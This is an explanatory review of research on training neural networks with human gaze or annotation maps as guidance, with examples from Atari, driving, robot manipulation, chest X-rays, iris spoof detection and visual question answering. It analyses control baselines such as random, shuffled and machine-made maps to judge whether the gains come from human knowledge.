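The team recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari video games with an eye tracker. They turned the gaze for each frame into a soft-edged mask, with fainter and wider spots where the player had looked shortly before or would look shortly after. Training penalised the squared difference between this mask and a map of how strongly the network's last convolutional layer responded at each place. Once trained, the model needs no gaze data. For each game and method, the team trained eight models from different random starts and tested each with 100 random seeds.

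Every game had two versions, and in the second the training images also contained a marker showing the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action from one frame to the next, so the marker predicts the next action well, but a model that relies on it keeps repeating its own previous action. The table gives mean scores for six of the games.

| Game | Normal, unguided | Normal, guided | With marker, unguided | With marker, guided |
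|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 506 | 675 | 406 | 568 |
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 1,888 | 991 | 1,602 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 9,306 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 1,123 | 263 | 437 |
| Up'n Down | 5,662 | 6,258 | 4,270 | 4,274 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 12,759 | 9,177 | 9,166 |

Guidance raised scores by an average of 13.0% across the 15 games in the normal version and 27.1% with the marker. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 21.5%, because a few games gained much more than the rest. In the normal version, guidance lowered scores in three games, by at most 3.5%. Part of the difference between the two averages arises because the marker lowers the unguided score that each gain is divided by. But the gain in points was also larger with the marker in 10 of the 15 games, so most of the difference is real.

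Guidance recovered only part of the score lost to the marker, though. In 11 of the 15 games, the guided model with the marker still scored below the unguided model without it. In Qbert, the marker lowered the unguided model's score by about 5,050 points, and gaze guidance recovered about 2,240 of them.

The marker may also have been unusually easy to rule out using gaze. The team describes it as something added to the training images. If it was not on the screen while people played, they could not have looked at it, so their gaze data was bound to mark that part of the image as irrelevant. Drivers, by contrast, do sometimes glance at the dashboard, so their gaze might not rule it out. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant things can distract experts, and they discarded episodes in which the player was distracted or played badly.

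OREO, a method that uses no human input, did as well as gaze on the normal games, also gaining 13.0% on average. It finds objects in the images automatically and hides some of them at random during training, so that the network can't depend on any single one. With the marker, it gained only 11.3%, less than half as much as gaze. Training with both methods gave gains of 21.9% on the normal games and 29.3% with the marker. Because OREO matched gaze on the normal games, the gain there is hard to credit to anything the players knew, and the evidence for gaze comes mainly from the games with a false cue.

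How a method uses the gaze also matters a great deal. The same recordings went into three earlier methods that likewise change only the training loss, and these gained between 1.3% and 5.2% on the normal games. Another method, ViSaRL, hands the gaze map to the network as an extra layer of the image. It scored 11.8% below the unguided model on the normal games and 1.4% below it with the marker. (The abstract's figure of 179% compares one method's gain with another's. No score rose by that much.)

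The team also recorded 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. They chose ten tasks that seemed especially likely to produce this kind of confusion and collected 20 demonstrations of each. Gaze improved the driving score, which combines route completion, collisions and other measures, by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with unfamiliar combinations of weather and lighting. These figures are weaker evidence than the Atari scores because the team trained only one model per method and two training runs of the same network can easily differ by several per cent.

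### Robot arms and the wrong kind of gaze

Atari players have little to look at besides the game, but someone teaching a robot with an awkward device may watch the device more than the task. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* with 16 volunteers who picked up a fork or a spoon and placed it in a cup or on a knife rest.

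Eight of the volunteers did the task in four ways: with their bare hands while wearing camera glasses, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a jointed "leader" arm that ends in a gripper, and with the same leader arm controlling a second robot arm some distance away. Half of them used these methods in reverse order. Controlling a second arm this way is common in robotics. It adds a slight delay, and the operator can't feel what the distant gripper touches. The other eight volunteers compared bare hands with two kinds of video headset.

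For each attempt, the team checked whether the person's gaze was on average closer to the object that mattered at that moment or to the hand or gripper. People's gaze was closer to the object significantly less often with the distant arm than with bare hands, in both picking and placing, probably because people know where their own hands are without looking but have to watch a gripper across the table. One of the headsets, which showed the scene from above, also tended to draw gaze towards the hand.

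The team trained robots on the gaze from the first four set-ups. The design isolates the effect of the gaze source, because the movement demonstrations were the same throughout, all recorded with the distant arm. For each source, a separate network learned to predict gaze and then estimated where a person would have looked in the robot's demonstration images. The software kept each image clear around that point and blended a fractal pattern into the rest. A policy (the network that chooses the arm's movements) learned from these altered images, and another learned without gaze. The robot made 16 attempts at each phase of the task, on a familiar table and on one with extra objects as distractors. The successes out of 16, converted from percentages, were as follows.

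| Source of the gaze | Pick, familiar | Place, familiar | Pick, distractors | Place, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Bare hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Leader arm | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Leader arm with distant robot | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The robot guided by gaze from bare hands did at least as well as the unguided one in every condition. Among distractors it succeeded in 24 of 32 attempts, compared with 9 for the unguided robot, and on the familiar table it succeeded in 28 of 32, compared with 22. Each cell had only 16 attempts, however. By Fisher's exact test, a difference as large as 12 successes to 7 would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and one as large as 11 to 3 about 1% of the time. So the benefit among distractors is fairly secure, but the benefit on the familiar table could be luck.

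The robot guided by gaze from the distant arm never picked up the fork, even on the familiar table, where the unguided robot succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts. One might have expected this gaze to work best, because people produced it on the same device that recorded the demonstrations.

Ishida and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the robot already knows the gripper's position from its joint sensors, so gaze that follows the gripper draws attention to redundant information and away from the fork. The other is that gaze that jumps between gripper and object is harder to predict, which would make the gaze predictor the problem rather than where people looked. The experiment can't separate the two. The training method probably made either problem worse, because a wrong estimate of the gaze point hides the fork under a pattern instead of merely failing to highlight it. A penalty in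 the loss would have made such errors less harmful.

The results with the hand-held gripper are harder to explain. Gaze recorded with the gripper worked as well as bare-handed gaze for picking, but it cut successful placements on the familiar table from 15 to 5. Yet where people looked did not differ significantly between the two set-ups. Placing depends on the fork's position relative to the cup, so a method that keeps only one area clear may show the policy one object and hide the other.

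Telling people where to look may be an easy remedy. When the experimenters told people to look at the fork while picking it up and at the cup while placing it, their gaze moved towards the objects with all the devices. But the robots learned from gaze recorded without this instruction, so nobody knows whether the instructed gaze would have trained better robots.

### Chest X-rays

It is difficult to say how much radiologists' gaze helps a model, even though it looks like ideal guidance. Knowing where to look on a chest film takes years of training. But most of the public gaze recordings come from two collections in which radiologists dictated their findings while an eye tracker ran, so a model trained on the gaze usually gets the expert's description of the film as well.

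In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating the two. They trained a classifier for eight labels, such as pneumonia and enlarged heart, on 1,984 X-ray studies and tested it on 400 others from the same collection. They added one kind of training information at a time. According to the paper, the classifier saw only the X-ray at test time.

| Information used in training | AUC | F1 |
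|---|---|---|
| X-rays, labels and boxes around anatomical regions | 0.821 | 0.579 |
| The same, with dictated transcripts | 0.822 | 0.621 |
| The same, with gaze as a further input | 0.834 | 0.629 |
| The same, with gaze also as a target for the attention map | 0.857 | 0.656 |

According to the abstract, gaze supervision raised F1 by 13.3%, which is the relative difference between the first row and the last. More than half of that rise came when transcripts were added, before the model received any gaze data. From the second row to the last, F1 rose by 5.6%. AUC is better evidence for gaze supervision because nearly all of its rise came in the last two steps.

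However, the last step changed more than the gaze, because the enhanced version also includes a loss that matches images with transcripts, which was optional before. The third row is the cleaner test, and it shows gains of 0.012 in AUC and 0.008 in F1. On 400 films from a single hospital, without repeated training runs, differences of that size are hard to tell from noise. Some of the paper's own figures disagree by more than these gains. The final F1 is 0.656 in one place and 0.62 in another. For fluid in the lungs, F1 is given as both 0.86 and 0.56, while the precision and recall in the same table imply about 0.60.

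Riju and colleagues then had six language models write reports from the classifier's predictions, and used an automatic labeller to check how well the findings in these reports matched the real ones. With five of the six models, the gaze-supervised version beat the version without gaze by 0.05 to 0.48 in F1. With the sixth, the gaze-supervised version scored 0.213 and the version without gaze scored 0.394. The gain can't be attributed to gaze alone, because it depends so much on which language model writes the report.

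In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a larger system, called CoGaze, on much more data. They used 240,422 chest X-rays with their reports, of which only 1,711 came with gaze data. For those, the model learned to match each dictated sentence to the patches of the X-ray it describes, using where the radiologist was looking while dictating it as the target. The team then tested how well the model wrote reports for X-rays it had not seen, again using an automatic labeller, this time for 14 kinds of finding.

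A version of the model trained only to match X-rays with reports reached an F1 of 0.507. Adding the gaze task raised this to 0.522, and adding disease classification as well raised it to 0.525. But the gaze task also introduced the dictated transcripts, which the first version didn't use, so the gain of 0.015 reflects the combined effect of gaze and transcripts. Isolating the effect of gaze would have required a version that used the transcripts but had to learn without gaze data which image patches they described. There is also no result for the complete model without gaze.

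The team did vary the number of gaze recordings in the complete model, and the results are rather awkward for it.

| X-rays with gaze | F1 |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.489 |
| 182 | 0.507 |
| 856 | 0.517 |
| 1,711 | 0.525 |

With 18 gaze recordings, the complete model did worse than the simple version with none, and with 182 it only matched that version. The two versions also differ in the disease task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gaze, but it doesn't support the idea that a handful of recordings is useful. Beyond 182 recordings, the score rose with every increase, which suggests that more gaze data would still help.

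The method of comparing gaze with the model's own map affected F1 more than the gaze itself did, so a poor choice of method would have erased the whole gain. F1 ranged from 0.503 to 0.525 across the three measures of the gap that Liu and colleagues tried, and turning the gaze into a hard-edged mask gave 0.509. CoGaze also receives the patient's symptoms and history. Leaving these out lowered F1 from 0.525 to 0.499, so the clinical notes helped at least as much as the radiologists' eye movements.

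CoGaze's abstract reports a gain of 23.2 points in AUC on diseases the model had no specific training for. The figure comes from recognising tuberculosis on X-rays from Shenzhen, where CoGaze scored 94.7 out of 100 and the best rival scored 71.5. The rival has a different network, different training tasks and no clinical notes. EGMA, an earlier gaze-trained model, scored 40.4 on the same X-rays, which is worse than guessing, though it had learned only from the small set of X-rays with gaze data. Gaze alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work at another hospital.

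The third model tries to learn the order in which radiologists look, as well as where. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, built GazeX on Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text. They turned 2,442 recordings from five radiologists into short videos in which the areas of interest light up one after another. They then trained GazeX to link each finding to the area where the radiologist had looked, to follow the sequence, and to put shuffled videos back in order.

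Leaving out any of the exercises made GazeX's findings less accurate, and leaving out either of the two about sequence reduced accuracy the most. This is a proper comparison of versions of one model, and the complete version's advantage was statistically significant. But the exercises also teach GazeX the radiologists' dictated findings, so removing one takes away text as well as gaze data. The team could have tested the effect of gaze itself by keeping the exercises and substituting gaze data from a different patient's film.

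The comparison with Qwen2-VL isolates the effect of guidance even less, because the team had already fine-tuned that model on boxes made from the same kind of gaze data. GazeX's predictions of where radiologists looked correlated with their real gaze positions at about 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, but this measures only agreement with human gaze. GazeX also missed fewer findings than Qwen2-VL when the team treated the radiologists' majority view as the truth. However, GazeX was trained on recordings by the same group of radiologists, so it may have had an advantage from learning what they usually mention.

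All three models improved when their makers added gaze, which is some evidence that it helps. The changes that come closest to a fair test raised F1 or AUC by about 0.01 to 0.03, and dictation or changes to the training tasks could explain part of each gain.

### Fake irises

Iris scanners at borders have to reject photographs of eyes, patterned contact lenses and glass eyes. Detectors do very well on the kinds of fake they were trained on, but new kinds are harder. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary, unguided network on 20,000 images. When set to reject 1% of real eyes, it let through only 0.7% of fakes. They then removed one of seven kinds of abnormal image from the training data and tested the network on that kind, repeating this for each of the others, with 12 training runs each time. Under this severe distribution shift, the unguided network accepted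 an average of 77.8% of the images it should have rejected.

For these tests, the team used 765 images that already had different kinds of human guidance. In one study, people had marked by hand the features that supported their decision. In another, an eye tracker had recorded experts and non-experts as they judged the images. The team also used masks from iris-recognition software as a comparison without human input. They changed only the maps and kept the network and the form of the loss the same, so this is the fairest comparison of different kinds of guidance among the studies here.

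The table gives the share of abnormal images that the unguided network accepted and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of map. The eye-tracking column is for the best of four versions, which used people's first impressions and removed stray glances. The hand-marks column is for the best of three versions.

| Kind left out of training | Unguided (%) | Eye tracking | Hand marks | Software masks |
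|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 55.4 | −36.2 | +8.8 | −5.2 |
| Diseased eyes | 93.8 | −4.1 | −5.4 | +2.1 |
| Eyes of the dead | 83.2 | +5.5 | +4.2 | +6.2 |
| Computer-generated irises | 98.3 | −14.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Printed photographs of patterned lenses | 23.4 | +16.0 | +1.7 | +9.2 |
| Patterned contact lenses | 91.7 | −6.0 | −3.4 | −5.9 |
| Artificial eyes | 98.7 | −35.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
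| Average | 77.8 | −10.6 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

All four versions of eye tracking lowered the average error by 8 to 11 points. With hand marks or software masks, the error was slightly higher than with no guidance. Eye tracking seems to have captured useful information that people's mouse clicks didn't.

Nearly all of the benefit came from printed photographs and artificial eyes. On the other five kinds of image, the best eye-tracking version lowered the error by only about half a point on average, because gains on some cancelled losses on others. If each kind counts as one observation, the average fall of 10.6 points has a standard error of about 7.4 points, so guidance might well bring no benefit on a new kind. Dowling and colleagues report significant improvements on four of the seven kinds and no significant losses, which is fair as a description of those seven. But their pooled estimates,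 which are meant to generalise to other kinds, have wide and largely overlapping ranges, from 42% to 93% for the best guided version and from 54% to over 100% for the unguided one.

The hand marks were more concentrated than the gaze maps, which could have explained why they failed, but the team found that blurring them until the two were equally spread out didn't help. The instructions may also have been a problem, because the people who made the marks had to highlight five features that supported their decision. Someone who had seen only two good reasons would have had to find three more, and someone who had relied on a general impression of the texture would have had to break it up into spots. The team also suspects that marking only the signs of a fake leaves out subtler texture that people take in without deciding to. However, different people supplied the marks and the gaze data, so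 the difference in results may partly come from differences between the two groups of examiners.

Even the best guided network still accepted about two thirds of the images it should have rejected. Nobody could use it at a border.

### What the size of the gain depends on

The clearest influence on how much guidance helps is whether the test contains something that misleads the unguided model. Gaze helped about twice as much in Atari with the false marker as without it. The robot guided by bare-handed gaze gained 6 successes over the unguided robot in 32 attempts on the familiar table, but 15 among distractors. This is partly because familiar tests leave little room for improvement. The unguided robot already placed the fork in 15 of 16 attempts, and the iris detector trained on all the tricks made almost no mistakes.

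However, a change in the test data doesn't automatically make guidance more valuable. In the driving simulator, the gain was practically the same on familiar and unfamiliar routes. New weather and lighting change how the road looks, but they may not break the link between a false cue and the right action. Guidance becomes more valuable only when that link breaks, because until then a model that uses the cue keeps working. In the iris tests, nobody knows in advance which cue a new trick will make unreliable, which may be why guidance helped so much with some kinds of trick and not at all with others.

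Results for text are similar when the test data resemble the training data. The highlighted phrases in film reviews raised accuracy by less than four percentage points, and the unguided model already performed well on that test. HINT's larger gain in visual question answering came from a test where the answer frequencies differed from those in training.

More guidance generally helps, but in two of the Atari games, 20% of the gaze data was enough for reasonable performance when all the demonstrations were kept. CoGaze, by contrast, was still improving when it had used every available gaze recording. The Atari models had gaze data for whole games, while CoGaze had it for fewer than one in a hundred X-rays.

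More ordinary data should make guidance less necessary only if it includes enough cases where a misleading cue fails for the model to stop relying on it. A million more frames with the action marker would make an Atari model rely on the marker more. These experiments don't test the effect of more data cleanly, because none of the teams held the guidance fixed, varied only the number of ordinary examples, and reported the gain at each step. The iris results give a hint at most. The network with 20,000 images made almost no errors, but it faced only familiar tricks, so its success is little evidence of whether more images would have prepared it for new ones.

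The size of the relevant region is the least studied of the three. A small region should favour guidance, since it excludes most of the image. Picking up a fork fits this, as only one small object matters and gaze from two of the four devices clearly helped when there were distractors. Placing involves two objects and the space between them, and only bare-handed gaze gave a large gain there. GazeX also agreed with radiologists much more closely than Qwen2-VL did on a group of mostly local findings, such as fractures, lung lesions and implanted devices, though agreement isn't accuracy. At the other extreme, the software masks for the irises follow the anatomy of the eye rather than the signs of a fake, so the network can still use almost any texture inside the approved area. But the hand marks were small and precise and didn't help either, since a small region is useful only if it is the right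 one.

All these results come from simulators, a laboratory table or stored images. None of the teams compared a guided and an unguided model in everyday use, where the operators are busy and the cases aren't chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues intend GazeX as an assistant whose suggestions a radiologist checks. They say its effect on reporting speed, missed findings and false alarms still has to be measured in studies with radiologists at work.

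## Does the gain come from what the human knows?

A guided model can outperform an unguided one even when the guidance is worthless, because any extra term in the loss changes how training goes. Suppose software masks a random tenth of every hand film instead of the tag. The mask covers the tag on about one pre-puberty film in ten, and the penalty makes the tag slightly less useful there. On the other films, the penalty still makes the network less sensitive to small changes, which can keep it from fitting the training films too closely. This effect, called regularisation, often improves accuracy on new data and requires no knowledge of hands.

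A comparison with an unguided model can't separate regularisation from the human's knowledge. For that, researchers need control guidance, which goes through the same training procedure but consists of random, irrelevant, uniform or machine-made marks. The gain then has two parts:

guided − unguided = (control − unguided) + (guided − control).

The first bracket is what the procedure achieves without the human's marks, and the second is what those marks add. How the gain divides between them depends on which control is used. A machine-made map may contain much of what a person would have marked, while a random map contains none of it and may itself do harm.

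### Random maps in visual question answering

The best-known use of control guidance concerns HINT and SCR, Wu and Mooney's self-critical method. Both had produced large gains on VQA-CPv2, a set of questions about photographs in which the usual answers differ between training and test. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test, so a model that ignores the photograph and gives the usual answer from training does badly.

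Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, asked whether the guided models did better because they used the right parts of the photograph. They took a trained, unguided model and trained it further with each method on the questions that had human cues, then repeated this with irrelevant cues and with random ones. They made the irrelevant cues by subtracting each human score from 1, so the objects that people had ignored became the important ones. For the random cues, they gave each region a random score between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a similar dataset without the shift in answers, and the team trained separate models on it.

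| Further training | VQA-CPv2 test | VQA-CPv2 training set | VQAv2 validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human maps | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant maps | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random maps | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 49.1 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 49.2 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 49.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| Loss without maps | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

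HINT raised accuracy on the shifted test by 8.1 points with human maps and by 8.0 with random ones. The result was the same when the software drew new random scores on every pass through the data, so the gain didn't depend on directing the model to the same wrong places each time. None of the differences between human, irrelevant and random cues was statistically significant on this test.

The loss in the last row pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one:

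total loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ × BCE(scores, 0),

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question. The team applied it to only 1% of the training questions. It isn't obvious why this works. Suppose the right answer to some kind of question is "no" 80% of the time. A model that ignores the photograph would normally give "no" a score of 0.8 and "yes" a score of 0.2. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at 0.4 and 0.1, which still leaves "no" ahead. So the benefit presumably comes from the way a few passes of training disturb the model, and the paper doesn't trace how.

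The unguided model got 41.1% of the yes-or-no questions right, worse than chance, because it had learned to favour "no". HINT raised this to 65.2% with human maps and 66.9% with random ones. The gain was much smaller on questions that ask for neither yes or no nor a number, where HINT with human maps raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 47.5%. Anything that weakens the bias towards "no" improves the overall score, whether or not the model uses the photograph.

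Shrestha and colleagues also point to the accuracy that the guided models lost. With human maps, HINT lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on the training questions and by 3.1 on VQAv2. They say a model that really used the photograph should do well on both training and test questions. This argument is much weaker than the one from random maps, because a model that stops relying on a proxy should lose accuracy wherever the proxy still works.

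Even the models trained on human cues seldom relied on what people had marked. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region that influenced it most was not among the three most relevant regions according to the human cues. By this measure, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were improperly grounded. The share was even higher for the models trained on bad cues.

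Those percentages also limit what the experiment can prove. If training barely changed what the models relied on, little of the human knowledge reached them, and the test can't show how much it would have helped. Some results suggest that it had a small effect. On questions whose answers are neither yes or no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones. It scored higher with random cues on yes-or-no questions, so the overall scores were level.

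### Replies to the random-map result

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, set out to find a form of guidance that random maps could not replace. Their method trains a model to answer correctly when it is given only the important objects, to have low confidence when it is given only the unimportant ones, to keep its answer independent of the unimportant objects, and to produce an attribution map that resembles the human one.

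The team compared this with two controls on three sets of questions. For one control, they ran the whole method on random importance scores. For the other, they hid random objects during training and used no guidance. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the shifted tests.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random hiding, no guidance | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
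| HINT's loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random guidance | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS beat the better of the two unguided models by 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points, and by 0.8 to 3.0 points on the familiar tests. With random guidance, the same method did worse than no guidance, so its gains can't be a side effect of the extra losses. HINT and SCR were no better than the unguided models here, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues. On VQA-HAT, the team left yes-or-no and number questions out of the scoring, so a model could not gain just by saying "no" less often.

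The share of the gain credited to human knowledge depends heavily on the choice of control. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS scored 10.5 points more with real guidance than with random guidance, but this gap exaggerates the value of real guidance, because training a model to answer from random objects makes it worse. Random hiding is a fairer comparison, and it accounts for 2.3 of the 7.0 points that VisFIS gained over training on labels alone. Real guidance accounts for the other 4.7.

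Only the VQA-HAT guidance came from people, through the same mouse-made maps that HINT used, and the advantage was smallest on that dataset. The CLEVR-XAI pictures are computer-generated and come with exact masks. For GQA, Ying and colleagues worked out the relevant objects from the program that had generated each question. They therefore have good evidence that correct information about relevance helps, but weaker evidence that people supply it well enough.

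*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) suggests another reason why earlier tests found so little. The models in these studies work from a detector's list of objects in the photograph, and the list is often wrong. In the GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. If the detector mislabels a cow, guidance teaches the model to answer "cow" from an object labelled as something else.

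Reich and Schultz corrected the lists in the training data and marked an object as relevant only if its name and properties matched the question. On shifted test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant to the question, VisFIS had raised accuracy by 1.7 points with the faulty training lists. With the corrected lists, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over an unguided model trained on the same lists. A plain loss on the attention weights, which earlier studies had dismissed as useless, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with the faulty lists but raised it by 3.6 with the corrected ones.

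They also tried looser marks on the corrected lists, counting any object in roughly the right place as relevant. In the original lists, this rule marks an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 under the strict rule. With the looser marks, VisFIS gained 3.9 points instead of 6.3. Regularisation does not easily explain a gain that grows as the marks become more accurate. But the corrected lists are an artificial experimental setup, and the same corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where the annotations were sparser and the questions less closely tied to particular objects.

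The tests may also be at fault. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured how often models pass shifted tests without using the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, an unguided model of the kind that Shrestha and colleagues used answered 36% of the questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects, and 14% while relying on them. High accuracy on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the photograph, and a tie there between human and random maps does little to show that human maps are useless in general.

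Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by changing the answer in the model's input while keeping the question the same. For a question about which animal was in the picture, they might change "cat" to "dog" in the object list. The same kind of model scored 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the altered ones, and it answered only 3.7% of the altered questions correctly without using the relevant objects. Training on corrected object lists, without any guidance loss, raised its score to 64.4%. Comparing human maps with random ones would be far more informative on a test like this.

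### Robots trained on their operators' gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also used control guidance, with a robot in a physical laboratory. Twenty people steered the robot through 40 tasks, producing 12,000 demonstrations, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen. Operators saw one camera's picture at a time, but the robot's policy uses all three cameras, so software estimated where each gaze point would fall in the other two pictures.

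The team trained π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. To the training loss, they added the divergence between the recorded gaze and the attention weights of a late layer, with a guidance weight λ of 0.001. The robot needs no gaze data after training. They tested each method on 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task. In half of the trials, they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors.

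Guidance raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. The rate rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in the familiar scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in the changed ones. Every task improved, by 3 to 25 percentage points.

For six of the tasks, the team also trained policies on other targets. Uniform targets gave every patch of the image equal weight, central targets favoured the middle, and machine-made targets came from software that predicts where people look.

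| Target for the attention weights | Success (%) | Change from unguided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | |
| Uniform | 49.5 | −10.0 |
| Central | 55.5 | −4.0 |
| Machine-made | 67.2 | +7.7 |
| Human gaze | 73.5 | +14.0 |

The robot results are very different from those in visual question answering. Meaningless targets made the robot worse, so the gain doesn't come from just any regularisation. But machine-made targets, which required no eye tracking, gave 7.7 of the 14.0 points gained (55%). The operators' own gaze added the other 6.3 points. If each of these figures rests on 100 trials per task, as the main results do, chance variation between trials would produce a 6.3-point difference less than 2% of the time.

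The 7.7 points still draw on human knowledge, because the software is a published model for predicting gaze in first-person video, and models of that kind learn from recordings of other people's eye movements. The comparison is therefore between what people in general tend to look at and what these operators looked at during these tasks. The operators' gaze isn't necessarily better for training a model. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors*, argue that human attention isn't guaranteed to be optimal for machine reasoning. They trained attention on links between words and image regions that software had learned from paired questions and photographs.

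The human targets may also have been worse than necessary. Averaged over five tasks, the software failed to transfer the gaze to the right wrist camera 29% of the time and to the left one 21% of the time. In those cases it used a central target, and using only central targets lowered success.

The gain depended heavily on the guidance weight, λ. With λ = 0.001, human gaze raised the success rate on the six tasks from 59.5% to 73.5%. With λ = 0.01 the rate was 58.0%, slightly below the unguided rate, and with λ = 10 it was 38.0%. A tenfold increase from the best value therefore eliminated the gain, whereas in the digit tests by Ross and colleagues a weight ten times too high did little harm. The best value was also the smallest one tried, so the real optimum may be lower still.

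Pani and colleagues describe no separate set of trials for choosing the weight. The success rates for λ = 0.001 are identical to the main results on all six tasks, so the trials that identified the best weight also produced the headline figures. This biases the results in the method's favor, though probably not by much. Each average over 600 trials has a standard error of about 2 points, and picking the best of three equally good policies would add less than 2 points on average. The comparison of weights doesn't include the other 12 tasks, where the average gain was 8.8 points. If the team chose the weight using only the six tasks, the 8.8-point gain is the less biased estimate.

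Luck in training is a bigger worry than luck in the trials, because the paper reports no repeated training runs. Two further results make it less likely that the whole gain is luck. With OpenVLA, a different robot model, gaze raised average success over six tasks from 45.2% to 55.7%, and in a simulator it raised success from 57.9% to 69.6%. But neither test included control guidance, so they support the total gain but don't show where it comes from.

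The weight also affects the comparison between human gaze and machine-made targets. Moving from the best weight to the next one lowered the score by 15.5 points, while replacing human gaze with machine-made targets lowered it by 6.3. Pani and colleagues report trying several weights for human gaze but don't report doing the same for the controls. If the machine-made targets work best at some other weight, the part of the gain that comes from human gaze could shrink or disappear.

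### Agreement with people without better accuracy

None of the GazeAct targets tests whether a robot needs gaze recorded for the scene in front of it. The uniform and central targets differ from gaze in shape as well as content. Shuffled gaze, which pairs each image with the gaze recorded for a different image, is a closer match to real gaze because it preserves how concentrated the maps are and where people tend to look overall.

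Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used this control with a vision transformer that recognises objects in photographs. The human maps came from SALICON, which has 10,000 training images and uses people's mouse data in place of eye-tracking recordings. Knights trained one copy of the network on the correct maps and another on shuffled ones, then compared both with the original.

The network trained on the correct maps agreed better with people than either of the others on all five measures. Some of its biases also moved closer to people's. People tend to look at small objects more than large ones relative to their size, while the original network did the opposite. Training on the correct maps reversed the network's bias, while training on the shuffled maps only removed it. People also look more at living things, and the network's bias toward them rose from 0.021 to 0.029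 with correct maps and to 0.025 with shuffled ones, compared with 0.077 in people. So about half of that increase came from training on human maps of any scene, rather than from the match between map and image.

The guided network had practically the same accuracy as the original on ordinary photographs, distorted ones, and ones with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Knights reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, of between 89 and 243 to 1 in favour of no difference. These calculations compare the guided network only with the original, not with the shuffled control.

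The training method made accuracy unlikely to change in either direction. A second term in the loss penalised the network for departing from the original network's final description of each image, and Knights froze the part that turns this description into a class. The experiment is good evidence that human gaze can change attention without damaging recognition, but much weaker evidence about whether gaze could improve recognition if training allowed it. A similar procedure with ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7% and also reduced its agreement with people.

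Accuracy can also improve while a model's attribution maps agree less with the correct ones. In the CLEVR-XAI tests, the full VisFIS method raised accuracy under shift by 7.0 points over the model trained on labels alone, but the correlation between its maps and the correct ones fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Ying and colleagues examined about four million individual predictions to see when agreement goes with accuracy. When the map was faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the map also closely matched the correct one, and about 12.5% of the time if it didn't match at all. Matching made almost no difference when the map was unfaithful. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that guidance has to change what the model computes as well as its attribution maps.

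*CAMAL* (2026) trains attention on outlines of the relevant objects. As is more usual, it reports that this mainly improved the attention itself, while the task gains were smaller and depended on the setting.

### Controls for a convincing comparison

Each control removes a different explanation for the gain, so the choice depends on what a study wants to claim.

| Control | What it rules out if the human guidance still does better |
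|---|---|
| The same further training without guidance | The gain came from extra training |
| A loss or random hiding that uses no maps | The gain came from ordinary regularisation |
| Random or inverted maps | Any map would have done |
| Uniform or central maps | The model only needed to spread its attention or look at the middle |
| Shuffled human maps | The model only needed to learn where people usually look |
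| Machine-made maps | Software could have supplied the same information |

Someone who only wants a better robot can skip most of the table and compare human gaze with the machine-made maps that are easiest to produce. To support a claim that the model has learned from an expert's judgment, the most important comparison is with the shuffled maps, since they come from the same expert. Radiologists' gaze maps should be shuffled only among X-rays of the same view. Otherwise, the control maps will often fall outside the lungs and look worse than they should.

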